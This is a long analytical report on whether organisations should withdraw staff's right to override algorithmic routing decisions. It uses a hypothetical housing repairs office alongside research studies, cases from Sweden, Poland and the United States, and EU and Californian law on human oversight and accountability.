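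Yao (2026), in *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, accepts that some skills become obsolete but argues that people would need to keep certain abilities even if an AI carried out every task perfectly. Somebody would still have to decide what the task is for, explain the results and notice when the goal needs changing. In the invented office, overrides for frail tenants could show that the definition of "urgent" was wrong, whereas a perfect model would keep applying it. Yao's argument is philosophical and includes no measurements, but it identifies a kind of knowledge that accuracy tests on the model would miss.

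### What the model loses

Each override in a good log is an error report. Once someone has confirmed the outcome, it can also serve as a training label, the correct answer attached to a past case so that a model can learn from it. The hypothetical office's 350 correct overrides a month would provide 4,200 confirmed errors a year.

After a ban, the office has to retrain the model on the results of its own routing. Suppose the damp-patch report goes to the standard queue. A repairer comes two weeks later, repaints the ceiling and closes the job as a standard repair. If the office assumes that the job closed in the correct queue, it trains the next version of the model to send similar reports there too. The selective labels problem then affects the training data, and each round of retraining can reinforce the mistake.

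How much the loss of overrides matters depends on what people record later. A repairer who writes "burst pipe above, should have been urgent" gives the office a good label without any override. The loss of staff judgements is more serious where no one can tell from later records which route was right, as in an employment office.

Overrides can also give early warning that the cases have changed. Bauer and colleagues discuss "concept drift", in which the patterns a model learned from old data stop being accurate. Staff then have to make the decisions themselves until there are enough new cases to retrain the model. They can therefore need their skills most when the model stops working, which may be long after they last practised.

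Suppose the invented office's landlord takes over a block with old pipes, and the model starts sending 30 urgent reports a month from that block to the standard queue. If clerks spot and override these decisions, a manager can see the problem within a month from 30 log entries with the same address and similar reasons. If overrides are banned, the first signs are complaints and repairers' notes, which arrive later and at different desks. If the office takes three months to connect them, 90 urgent cases will have gone to the wrong queue, costing €45,000.

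Without overrides, the office could still detect some changes, such as the new block, from a monthly count of reports by building. But the count wouldn't show when tenants start using familiar words differently, such as writing "damp" for serious leaks because an online form offers no better option. A clerk who speaks to tenants would be more likely to notice that.

### When twenty ways of working become one

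Balasubramanian, Ye and Xu (2022), in *Substituting Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, extend the argument from individual staff to the whole organisation. They expect that replacing human decisions with machine learning will leave an organisation with fewer different routines, or regular ways of working, and that people will know less about why a routine works and in what circumstances. Both changes could worsen what they call the myopia of learning, which Balasubramanian (2024), in *AI and Machine Learning*, explains as too much focus on the here and now.

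Balasubramanian gives the example of a firm that wants the best five of 100 applicants for a job. Software can choose them in seconds using patterns in past decisions, but it may reject an excellent candidate who does not fit those patterns. People have their own biases, but they can try a different approach, see how it turns out and tell their colleagues.

In the hypothetical office, one clerk might start ringing the flat above whenever a tenant reports a damp ceiling. If the calls help find leaks early, other clerks can copy the practice, and the office can add a question about the flat above to its form. Once the model makes every decision, no clerk has a reason to try calling.

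This is a theory, and Balasubramanian and colleagues say that the risk will vary by setting. Balasubramanian also notes that the work did not consider recent generative AI tools, which might absorb more human experience. The theory also applies only if the organisation compares its different routines. If nobody checks whether the calls to the flat above find leaks, 20 clerks who each have their own habits will give inconsistent service, and the office will learn nothing from the differences.

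### When overrides are poor lessons

Overrides can also train a model to make mistakes. Of the office's 800 monthly overrides, 450 replace a correct route with a wrong one. If the office retrained the model as though staff were always right, it would add 450 wrong labels and 350 correct ones. The model's original routes would be more accurate labels for those 800 cases.

The errors would also bias the model towards needless referrals, because staff were wrong in 430 of the 630 cases they moved to the specialist and the model would be trained on those moves. The office should instead allow for how serious it is to miss an urgent case when it sets the model's cut-off, and keep the labels as a record of which cases were really urgent.

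Overrides help reviewers choose which cases to check. The model was wrong in 44 percent of the cases staff changed and 7 percent of those they left alone, so a reviewer who checks overrides will find about six times as many errors as one who checks the same number of other cases.

However, overrides identify only errors that staff already suspect. A planned random sample would also find some of the 650 errors a month that they miss. A sample of 500 cases would contain about 50 of the model's errors, and staff would have corrected 17 or 18 of them and missed the other 32 or 33. The sample would also provide an error rate for all cases, though it would need to be larger if the important errors are rare.

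An office can thus learn more from a planned sample than from hundreds of habitual changes that nobody reviews. An office that has never looked at its override log loses little of the model's training data by banning overrides, and could learn more than before if it spent some of the saved time on a sample. If finding the right route took ten minutes per case, a sample of 500 cases a month would take 83 hours, about half of the 167 hours that clerks now spend checking.

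### Choosing between the remedies

Four remedies can replace part of what staff and the model learn from overrides. The studies above give reasons to expect each to help, but none compares them in an office where staff can no longer override routing decisions.

| Remedy | What staff gain | What the model's data gain | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow decisions | Practice in judging a case before seeing the model's choice | A record of independent disagreements | Staff may rush, because nothing depends on their answer |
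| Returned outcomes | Knowledge of how the case turned out | Confirmed errors | Nobody sees the outcome of the rejected route |
| Random routing of harmless borderline cases | Little, unless somebody shares the results | Outcomes for routes the model would have rejected | Unsuitable where a wrong route could do serious harm |
| Periodic manual work | Practice at the whole task, with real consequences | Decisions that the model did not influence | Tenants bear the cost of clerks' mistakes |

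Returned outcomes should come first, because the other three are much less useful for learning without them. The office could send each clerk a monthly list of cases showing the model's route, the clerk's judgement and what the repairer found. The list would also remove the kind of doubt that bothered the tutors in the study by Faas and colleagues.

At one minute each, 500 shadow decisions take a little over eight hours a month, plus the time needed to find out how the cases ended. Because clerks answer before seeing the model's choice, the exercise avoids the weakness of the investment experiment. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, tested a similar order of work as a way to reduce over-reliance on AI. Participants first decided alone whether two faces matched, and saw the AI's answer only if it differed from theirs. With this method, clerks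 in the invented office would see the model's choice in about 40 of the 500 cases and could spend their time on those. They would still need the outcomes of the other 460, since clerk and model can agree and both be wrong.

Random routing does the most to correct the model's training data, but the office has to choose the cases carefully. Each month, it could send the specialist a random 100 of the reports that fall just short of the cut-off for referral, but it should not send a possible burst pipe to the standard queue as an experiment. The other tenants would be no worse off than under the model's normal rule, as long as the specialist had room. If none of the 100 cases were urgent, the trial would cost €5,000 in needless referrals. If at least ten were urgent, it would save more than it cost. The trial would also help show whether the office should lower the cut-off permanently.

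Periodic manual work comes closest to restoring all four steps. If clerks routed 5 percent of the month's cases by hand, each would handle 25, the same number as in the shadow exercise, but their decisions would take effect. The model could run in the background so the office could compare the two sets of routes afterwards. Manual work also prepares staff for days when the model is unavailable, and it suits new clerks especially well. Bauer and colleagues suggest giving novices limited access to a model while they train.

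Letting clerks route cases by hand is risky because nobody yet knows how well they do it unaided. The office should begin with a few months of shadow decisions and use the results to decide which cases clerks can safely route. Once new clerks start routing live cases, an experienced colleague should check any report mentioning water, gas or electricity that a new clerk plans to leave in the standard queue.

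## Who answers for a misrouted case

Suppose the damp-patch report stays in the standard queue and the ceiling comes down. The tenant asks who is responsible, which could mean any of four things:

- Who caused the error?
- Who could have known about it in time?
- Who feels responsible for it?
- Who must explain it and put it right?

Each question can have a different answer, and only the last concerns accountability. For example, a clerk may feel guilty about an error that a manager caused, and a landlord may have to pay for damage nobody could have foreseen.

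### One report, with and without the override right

The table applies the four questions to the damp-patch report. The model has no record of the morning call about the burst pipe upstairs.

| Question | Staff can override | Staff cannot override and no longer see the report |
|---|---|---|
| Who caused the error? | The model assigned the wrong queue, and the clerk who checked the report left it there | The model assigned the wrong queue, and managers had removed the check that might have caught it |
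| Who could have known? | The checking clerk, if the same clerk took the call or heard about it | The clerk who took the call knew about the pipe but not about the report |
| Who feels responsible? | Probably the checking clerk | Perhaps nobody |
| Who must explain and repair? | The landlord, usually through the clerk or a supervisor | The landlord, through whoever it has appointed, if anyone |

Whether the checking clerk deserves blame depends mostly on who took the call from the neighbour upstairs, which the log does not show. A clerk who took the call and then approved the standard queue made a mistake. If a colleague took it and told nobody, the checking clerk had the power to move the report but no reason to do so.

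The managers could have known from the override table that removing human override would leave about 180 more urgent cases in the standard queue each month. They are responsible for accepting that increase, even though they never saw any of the reports and could not have known about this particular pipe.

### How choice affects the feeling of responsibility

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how people's sense of responsibility changes when a system limits their options. They asked 274 people to oversee a simulated delivery drone in ten short videos. In each, an alarm announced a critical situation, such as bad weather. Ten seconds later, the video stopped and six possible actions appeared. One group could choose any of them. For the other groups, a simulated AI greyed out actions as unsafe, leaving four, two or one available. Participants had seven seconds to pick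 an action or reject them all.

In the first nine rounds, the AI always left the right action available. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that all participants experienced at least one. They then rated their own responsibility on a seven-point scale.

People with one available action felt less responsible for a crash than people with two, four or six. They also felt they had known less and contributed less to the outcome. The differences between having two, four and six actions were not significant.

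Accuracy followed the same pattern. People offered only one action made the best decisions, as expected, because that action was the right one. Offering two actions instead of six did not measurably improve accuracy, even though the four removed actions were all wrong.

All participants could also reject every action, but they did so in fewer than 2 percent of decisions. Faas and colleagues call this option a pseudo-choice, because doing nothing could not save the drone. A clerk who can only halt a report is in a similar position. The researchers also warn against leaving a person one suitable and one unsuitable action just to preserve a sense of responsibility.

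The experiment measured how responsible participants felt, which can differ from how responsible they were. No available action could have prevented the final crash, so participants with six actions were no more to blame for it than participants with one. Those with six may have felt more responsible partly because, in earlier rounds, people with several actions could crash the drone by choosing badly.

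Nobody's job or safety depended on the result, and most participants presumably had little experience with drones. None of them lost a choice they were used to having. The study therefore cannot show whether clerks who feel less responsible would check cases less carefully, or whether tenants would find it harder to get an explanation.

### Blame without control

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the nearest operator protects the technology's reputation but harms the operator.

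Her main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the reactor core, so the operators inferred it from the level in another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps.

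In a headline less than two weeks later, a newspaper blamed the accident primarily on human error. The operators had made it worse, but they had acted on incorrect information from a badly designed control room. Managers had also chosen not to shut down the reactor over a clogged pipe that had caused trouble for weeks, and an attempt to clear the pipe set off the accident.

Clerks with an override right can be in a similar position. They have one minute per report and may not know about a colleague's phone call, but the log records that they could have changed the queue and did not. In the invented office, staff leave 650 misrouted cases unchanged every month. If managers treat each one as a clerk's failure, they blame clerks for many errors that a minute's reading could not reveal.

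Removing the override right protects clerks from this kind of blame, but the blame may then fall on someone else with little control. Elish discusses announcements in which Google attributed nearly all of its self-driving test cars' accidents to human drivers. Many were rear-end collisions, and she suggests that the cars may have driven more cautiously than the people behind them expected. A repairs office could similarly blame the tenant for writing "damp patch" when the form offered no better description.

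Operators do not always get the blame. In the 1980s, a software error caused the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, to give patients massive overdoses while showing the technician that it had delivered no dose. By the time the accidents became public, nearly two years after the first overdose, investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish thinks this delay helped the technicians avoid blame, as did their inability to see the malfunction. Clerks who no longer see reports are in a similar position, and people are less likely to blame them than to blame clerks who read a report and left it alone.

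Elish's argument is based on a few well-known accidents and is about how the public perceives blame, so it cannot show how often operators are blamed unfairly or what a court would decide.

### Signing for the tool in Sweden

The Swedish Public Employment Service asked caseworkers to sign for decisions they had little power to change. In 2020, it introduced Prepare and Match, a programme in which job seekers choose a private company to coach them. A tool that Rambjer later studied determined most decisions about who could join.

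*Krom* (2021), a report by IFAU, a Swedish government institute that evaluates labour market policy, draws on interviews with 14 caseworkers in autumn 2020. Caseworkers could refuse a place to somebody the tool had recommended, for example because the person was about to start a full-time job. But to give a place to somebody the tool had rejected, they had to ask a special working group.

Some of the 14 interviewees had asked for an exception, but none had received approval. Several hesitated to contact the group that approves exceptions because they thought it was very strict, and one said asking took too much time when work was busy. About half did not mention the group when asked about exceptions, and some of these believed exceptions were impossible.

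Despite the lack of exceptions, all but one of the caseworkers said the tool's result sometimes conflicted with their own judgement. Most said this usually happened when they wanted to help somebody it had rejected. Of nearly 26,000 people the tool rejected in 2020, only 160 started the programme. About a third of the people it recommended did not start, partly because caseworkers were allowed to refuse them.

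Job seekers could not easily tell who had made the decision. Berman (2024), in *Too Far Away from the Job Market*, analysed the agency's decision letters. A caseworker signed each letter, but software had generated the reasons from a template, and the agency told caseworkers not to edit them. The template used "we" for the agency's assessment. Berman thinks readers could conclude that the caseworker had the final say and had written the explanation.

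The reasons could also be wrong. The software always listed length of unemployment as the most important factor, whether or not it was, and chose the other factors with a method that only approximates how the tool works. Berman gives the example of a 50-year-old, unemployed for two weeks, whom the tool rates as too close to finding work to need the programme. The person's age may have lowered their estimated chance of finding a job, yet the caseworker could end up signing a letter that lists age as a reason for the refusal.

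Neither the letters nor the agency's website mentioned the cut-offs, which the agency adjusted partly to control how many people joined. IFAU shows how much they mattered for somebody with an estimated 30 percent chance of finding work after 200 days on the register:

| When the caseworker ran the tool in 2020 | Result |
|---|---|
| Before 26 May | Refused as too close to finding work |
| 26 May to 7 December | Accepted, at the lowest rate of payment to the coaching company |
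| From 8 December | Accepted, at the middle rate |

The agency told IFAU that an internal misunderstanding had led it to set some of these cut-offs lower and closer together than it intended. This probably shut out people who should have qualified. A system error also treated foreign-born job seekers as Swedish-born, which probably placed some people in the programme when they needed more intensive help.

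The four questions have different answers here. Whoever entered the wrong cut-offs caused the wrongful refusals. Caseworkers could not have known, because they saw the recommendation but not the score. Managers were better placed to find out, but *Trustworthy AI in the public sector* (de Fine Licht and Berman, 2024) found that the agency's management lacked a thorough technical understanding of the tool. As for feeling responsible, a couple of caseworkers told IFAU that it could be easier to refuse somebody when they could point to the tool's result. The agency had the duty to explain and repair, although the letter was signed with the caseworker's name.

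Berman proposes a more honest letter, explaining that the tool estimates a person's need for support and that the agency sets the criteria for joining. The letter would include the sentence "I agree with this assessment" only if the caseworker did agree. This would separate the tool's estimate, the agency's criteria and the caseworker's judgment, which the original letter combined under "we".

A good explanation also gives the recipient facts to dispute. Berman quotes a letter in which Sweden's Social Insurance Agency reduced a person's disability compensation because they had worked 24 hours a week for over three months. The recipient could reply that the hours were wrong. A job seeker told only that "your city of residence" contributed to a decision has nothing to correct.

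The employment service could have given clearer reasons with little loss of accuracy. In its own tests, a much simpler model that adds up the effect of each factor was right 66 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent for the tool it used.

Arbetsförmedlingen has since replaced the programme. Its *Slutrapport uppdrag med anledning av en reformerad arbetsmarknadspolitisk verksamhet* describes the tool as one input to the caseworker's overall assessment. That makes the caseworker's signature more appropriate, provided that caseworkers can now depart from the tool in practice.

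### A right that staff rarely used in Poland

Polish employment advisers had more formal power than their Swedish counterparts because they could change a job seeker's category themselves. GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019) reports that many still treated the computer's result as final. Others treated it as one part of a broader assessment, and some adjusted the category to suit the job seeker. In an official evaluation, 44 percent of staff said the tool was useless in their everyday work.

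*Changing social citizenship through information technology* reports that about a third of job seekers fell into a category that excluded them from most employment programmes, and that they could not appeal against it. They also did not know how the system calculated their scores. Their main protection was therefore the adviser's right to change the category, and whether this helped depended on which adviser they met.

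*How Context Matters*, a later study of the same system, finds that policy, organisation, professional norms and technology all shaped how advisers oversaw it. An adviser who leaves a wrong category unchanged may be careless, or may be following a manager who discourages changes. An investigator who looks only at the formal right to override would blame the adviser in both cases.

The system ended because the Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group, campaigned against it and persuaded Poland's human rights commissioner to take the matter to the Constitutional Court. In 2018, the court ruled that the law behind the system was unconstitutional, and the government stopped using the system a year later.

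### Two disputes in the United States

In Michigan, staff had no chance to correct the MiDAS fraud findings before they took effect. When the state's unemployment agency later reviewed about 22,000 fully automated findings, it reversed 93 percent of them.

Redress was slow even though no caseworker could take the blame. In July 2022, almost nine years after the system started, the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* that people could sue the state for damages if they alleged that it had taken their money without due process. The state later agreed to a $20 million settlement. It was always clear which agency had made the findings, and the dispute was about whether the people affected could make it pay.

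UnitedHealth Group's subsidiary naviHealth used a program called nH Predict to estimate how long patients would need care in places such as nursing homes after leaving hospital. In a class action filed in Minnesota in November 2023, families of patients who had died alleged that the insurer used these estimates to stop paying for care that doctors considered necessary. They also alleged that, although employees could formally depart from the prediction, managers told them to keep stays within 1 percent of it and disciplined those who did not.

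UnitedHealth denies that the program makes coverage decisions and describes it as a guide. In February 2025, a federal judge dismissed most of the claims but allowed those for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith to continue. The judge did not decide whether the allegations were true. The ruling was based partly on documents in which the insurer told customers that clinical staff and doctors would make coverage decisions. An organisation that removes human override should therefore check what it has promised customers about who decides.

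### Does removal make responsibility clearer?

Supporters of removing human override can argue that it makes the right people responsible. As long as clerks can override the model, managers can blame them for errors caused by a poor model or a badly chosen cut-off. Once clerks cannot intervene, only the people who chose the model and its cut-off are left to answer for those errors.

This argument works best for errors caused by the cut-off. In the invented office, failing to send an urgent report to the specialist costs €500, and sending a non-urgent one costs €50. If *p* is the chance that a report is urgent, sending it to the specialist is cheaper when 500*p* is greater than 50(1 − *p*), which is when *p* is above one in eleven, or about 9 percent.

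Suppose the head of the office sets the cut-off at 30 percent to keep the specialist's queue short, and 200 reports a month each have a 20 percent chance of being urgent. Leaving them all in the standard queue misplaces about 40 urgent cases, at a cost of €20,000. Sending them all to the specialist would cost €8,000 in needless referrals. The head may have a good reason, such as a shortage of plumbers, but the head's decision still caused those 40 errors, and anyone with the scores could have predicted roughly how many there would be.

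Responsibility for the damp-patch report is harder to assign. The model lacked the information about the burst pipe, so its score for the report might have fallen below any sensible cut-off. Removing the clerk still leaves the supplier who built the model, the head of the office who chose it, and another person who decided not to connect the telephone log to it. Elish cites the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who calls this the problem of many hands: so many people contribute to a system that it is hard to identify who is responsible for a failure.

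The drone experiment also gives little support to the idea that responsibility moves elsewhere. Participants with only one action felt less responsible, but they did not hold the AI's developer more responsible. The results for the AI are less clear, because the abstract reports no change while the results section reports a significant difference between participants with one action and those with six. In either case, an AI cannot apologise to a tenant or pay for repairs.

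Outsiders could not easily tell who made the rules in Sweden and Poland. The Swedish agency did not tell job seekers about its cut-offs, and it took researchers to discover that some were wrong. In Poland, the ministry made many of the choices that shaped the scores, and *Changing social citizenship through information technology* notes that the tool's operating principles never went through the normal legislative process. Taking discretion away from frontline staff in these systems gave more power to people whom job seekers could not name or question.

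Removing human override can make responsibility clearer, but only if the organisation names the people who take it on and publishes enough for others to check their decisions. Otherwise, the change protects clerks from unfair blame but leaves the tenant with no one to complain to.

### Assigning the duties

An office should assign five duties before it withdraws the override right. In an office of 20 people, one person may have to hold several, but whoever sets the cut-off should not also review the errors it causes. The Swedish mistakes show why the office also needs a dated record of each cut-off it intended and the one the software actually used.

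The person who hears complaints needs the power to move a case the same day. A complaints officer who can only log the problem is as unable to reroute the case as the clerks are, and a fault such as a leaking ceiling goes unrepaired. Someone on every shift should also be able to stop the model without first proving that it is faulty. Enough staff must still know how to route cases by hand.

The tenant should receive compensation without having to show which employee was at fault. The landlord should pay it and charge the cost to the budget of the manager who withdrew the override right. At €500 each, the extra 180 misplaced urgent cases cost €90,000 a month, while removing the right saves about €14,000 in needless referrals and €7,500 in staff time. A manager whose budget includes only the savings will think the change is a success.

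| Duty | Who holds it in the invented office | What that person needs |
|---|---|---|
| Set the thresholds | The head of the office | A dated record of each cut-off, the reason for it and the errors it is expected to cause |
| Review errors | A senior clerk who did not choose the model or its cut-off | A monthly random sample, with outcomes, that includes cases nobody complained about |
| Hear complaints and explain decisions | A named complaints officer | The full case record and the power to move a case the same day |
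| Stop the system | The supervisor on each shift | Authority to switch to manual routing at once, and staff who can do it |
| Compensate | The landlord, from the budget of the manager who withdrew the right | A fund and a rule for paying without proof of an individual's fault |

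## Where the law requires that a person can change the decision

An office that wants to withdraw the override right may find that the law forbids it, or allows it only if somebody can still correct decisions afterwards. Four questions cover most routing systems:

1. Does the system decide something about a person? A model that chooses which server to repair first ranks machines, while one that chooses which claimant to pay first ranks people.
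2. How serious is the effect? Most of these laws apply only above some threshold, such as the loss of a benefit, a job or regular hours.
3. Is the person a worker or a member of the public? One routing decision can affect both, because it puts a tenant in a queue and gives an employee a task.
4. Which law applies, and from what date? Some of the main rules have not started yet.

Depending on the answers, the law may require an office to allow overrides or to offer reviews. Under an override duty, somebody must be able to change the system's output while the system is in use. Under a review duty, the person affected can ask somebody to reconsider the decision after it takes effect. An office with only a review duty can stop its clerks from changing routes, as long as a reviewer can change them later. In the damp-patch case, an override duty would let somebody send the plumber before the tenant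 complains.

| Law | Who can change the decision | When | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A reviewer at the organisation | After the person affected asks | 25 May 2018 |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | The overseers of a high-risk system | While the system is in use | 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| EU Platform Work Directive | Overseers and reviewers at the platform | During use, and after a worker asks | National laws due by 2 December 2026 |
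| California's SB 947 | A person who checks decisions to discipline or dismiss | Before the employer relies on the output | 1 July 2027 |

These laws place duties on the organisation, which can usually choose who carries them out, and none of them gives every clerk a right to override.

### Decisions that no person really makes

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must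 include suitable safeguards.

Removing clerks' right to override routes can bring a system under Article 22 for the first time. The office can argue that a person makes the decision as long as clerks can change the route. Without that power, the decision is solely automated, even if clerks still read every case.

Keeping a clerk who approves everything is not enough to meet the legal requirement. Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, the reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. In the SCHUFA case of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A model's urgency score could also count as an automated decision if clerks almost always follow it and the effect on the person is serious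 enough.

The hardest question for a repairs office is whether a decision's effect is serious enough for Article 22 to apply. A few days' wait for a new light bulb is not, but a delay in fixing a leak that makes a bedroom unusable might be. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 to clarify when organisations may automate decisions, so an office should check the current text before relying on it.

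### High-risk systems under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to override AI systems it classes as high-risk. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the Act with this year's changes marked. Under Article 14, the provider, usually the company that developed the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against relying on it too much and stop it. They must also be able to decide, in any particular situation, not to use it or to disregard, override or reverse its output.

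Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Together, the two articles require a working override and somebody with the authority to use it, but they do not require a person to check every routing decision. If the invented office's model were high-risk, the office could probably withdraw the override right from its 20 clerks and leave it with two supervisors. It could not then forbid the supervisors to change decisions. Capping the supervisors' overrides would also be difficult to defend, because a supervisor who had used up the month's allowance could not reverse the next bad decision.

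Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses. These include allocating work according to individual behaviour or personal traits, prioritising emergency calls, and triaging emergency patients. They also include public authorities' use of AI to decide who is eligible for essential benefits and services. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explains which systems count as high-risk, although the final version may differ.

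| System | High-risk under the draft? |
|---|---|
| Gives work to whoever is available, nearby or holds a required licence | Generally no |
| Gives a law firm's cases to associates according to their billing hours and how fast they answer email | Yes |
| Names the official who should assess a benefit claim | No |
| Assesses benefit claims for eligibility and puts them in order of priority | Yes |
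| Flags benefit claims for a fraud check | Yes, even though a person then investigates |

The EU's rule for which work-allocation systems count as high-risk could discourage employers from matching work to people's skills. Peru's assignment algorithm did not consider analysts' skill, so a similar system in the EU would probably not be high-risk. It probably would be if the agency improved it by sending complex cases to the analysts with the best past results. Amazon's warehouse managers complained that the staffing software did not account for individual strengths, and fixing that could also make the software high-risk under EU law.

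The European Commission says that whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, and that the Act requires human oversight once it is. An organisation therefore cannot avoid the high-risk category simply by keeping a person involved. Some systems on the list are exempt because they only do narrow procedural or preparatory work, such as sorting documents by type. A system that scores or ranks people's cases is unlikely to be exempt, and one that profiles people never is.

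These duties were due to start in August 2026. The European Union's amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), says that late technical standards and delays in setting up national supervision made compliance more burdensome than expected. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new start date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those used in employment and access to essential services, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

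The AI Act applies to systems already in use before the relevant date only if their design later changes significantly, although the original text also set a final deadline of 2 August 2030 for systems meant for public authorities. Removing the override function might count as a significant change, because it affects whether the system meets Article 14. An employer that removes the function before December 2027 might avoid the Act's override duty for years, but the GDPR would still apply.

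### Platform workers and other employees

The Platform Work Directive covers people who get work through digital platforms, such as food couriers and ride-hailing drivers, including those who are self-employed. Platforms must have enough people to oversee their automated decisions, and these people must have the training and authority to override them. Only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. Workers can also ask the platform to explain an automated decision or review a significant one, and it must answer a request for review within two weeks.

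The directive protects overseers from dismissal or discipline for doing this job. Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act contain no such protection, even though managers can easily discourage staff from using an override right, as happened in the Polish employment offices.

Governments had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reported that day that the Commission was urging them to do so swiftly and fully. A directive generally cannot impose duties on a private company until a country implements it, so platforms and workers need to check the national law.

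Employees outside platforms have less protection. In *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) point out that neither the GDPR, the AI Act nor the directive covers every tool that conventional employers use to manage staff. A scheduling system can comply with privacy law and still set unreasonable targets. Article 26 of the AI Act will require employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system, but Aloisi and De Stefano argue that telling workers shortly before a system is installed gives them no real influence.

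The planned Quality Jobs Act may fill some of these gaps, but as of 30 November 2026 the Commission had not yet proposed it. Roxana Mînzatu, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for the plan, hoped the Commission would propose it in early December and include a chapter on algorithmic management. Aloisi and De Stefano want that chapter to guarantee independent human review and keep employers responsible for software they buy. Employers have no duties under the act until the EU adopts it and its rules take effect.

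### Discipline and dismissal in California

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947 on 30 September 2026. Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports that the state's union federation sponsored the bill, while the Chamber of Commerce opposed it, citing compliance costs and possible penalties.

Under the statute reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss somebody. An employer that relies primarily on the system's output must have a person corroborate the decision, for example with personnel files, the employee's work or witness interviews. If that person cannot corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision. The employer must give the employee written notice, and the employee can ask for a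 description of the data about them that the system used. Each violation carries a civil penalty of $500.

Ordinary task routing falls outside this duty because giving an employee a ticket or a delivery is neither discipline nor dismissal. But if a routing system records how fast each clerk works and the employer later uses those records to dismiss the slowest, a person has to check that decision.

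Some of the statute's other bans have no such limit. Employers may not use an automated decision system to infer protected characteristics, such as race or religion, or to predict which workers will exercise their legal rights and then act against them. An employer that used a system to give worse shifts to workers it predicted would file complaints would break the law even if a manager approved every shift.

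SB 947 also leaves California's privacy regulations in force. As adopted in 2025, these regulations class allocating work as a significant decision for the businesses they cover. A person counts as involved in the decision only if they can interpret the output, review it and have the authority to change the decision. An employer that checked only SB 947 could wrongly conclude that California has no rules on automated task routing.

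### Do human overseers protect anyone?

These laws assume that people who can correct a system will do it well. Green reviewed 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* and argues that people mostly can't correct algorithms well. They defer to wrong advice and override good advice. Green also argues that oversight rules do harm, because they make a flawed algorithm look safe and let the agency that chose it shift responsibility to the overseer. Green would instead require agencies to justify using an algorithm and show evidence that their form of oversight works, then submit the plan to public review before adopting it.

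The usual reply, which is largely true, is that oversight fails when overseers lack authority, time or information. The Polish advisers often lacked usable authority, the Swedish caseworkers lacked information, and the clerks in the invented office lack time. The law addresses only some of these problems, since Article 26 mentions authority, training and support but sets no minimum time for a review.

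Overseers can perform poorly even under good conditions. The bail judges had full authority to depart from the algorithm, but most of them did worse than it did. Green's demand for evidence is therefore reasonable even where overseers are well equipped. These failures do not justify removing every override, however, because an override can be worth keeping even when it adds errors, as in the invented office. An office that uses overseers to meet its legal obligations should test their decisions as it would test the model's.

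### An IT ticket, a benefits case and a shift

A ticket about a broken printer concerns a machine, and a delay is unlikely to significantly affect the person who reported it, so the company can normally let a model choose the queue and withdraw the right to override it. The company should also check how the model chooses the technician. The AI Act's high-risk rules should not apply if it picks whoever is free or has the right certificate. If it uses technicians' past speed or customer ratings, it allocates work by individual behaviour, and from December 2027 the company will need overseers who can reverse its choices.

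When a model sorts benefit claims into standard and urgent queues, a mistake can leave a claimant without money for weeks. The draft guidelines place the model outside the high-risk category if it only directs claims to the team that handles them, such as housing benefit. If it assesses claimants' eligibility and ranks their claims, it is high-risk. The classification is less certain for a model that ranks claims by urgency alone, but the draft treats systems that prioritise home care as high-risk, so the benefits office should plan for the same result.

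Article 22 of the GDPR may already apply to the benefits office if a delay affects the claimant seriously enough. The office would then need a legal basis for fully automated routing and a way for claimants to challenge it. The AI Act's override duty starts in December 2027, or later if the system qualifies for the grace period. Once the duty applies, the office can still remove most clerks' right to override, but somebody must be able to reverse a route while the claim is waiting, so a complaints desk alone will not be enough.

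Whether the law requires that a person can change a worker's shift depends on where the worker is and who employs them. A European shop that ranks staff by punctuality, customer ratings and how often they decline shifts is very close to the draft's example of a high-risk scheduler. Scheduling by availability alone would avoid the rule on personal traits. A significant change to someone's regular hours could still count as a decision about their terms of work, but the timing of a lunch break within a shift would not.

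A courier who works through a platform should be able to get a human review of a significant decision, once national law provides for it. The platform may let software offer delivery slots, but a person must decide whether to suspend the courier's account.

California's SB 947 does not require a human check when software assigns an ordinary shift, though the state's privacy regulations may apply. If the software cuts an employee's shifts as a punishment for lateness, the employee could argue that this is a disciplinary decision, a term the statute does not define. From July 2027, a cautious employer would therefore have a manager check the lateness records before the cut takes effect.

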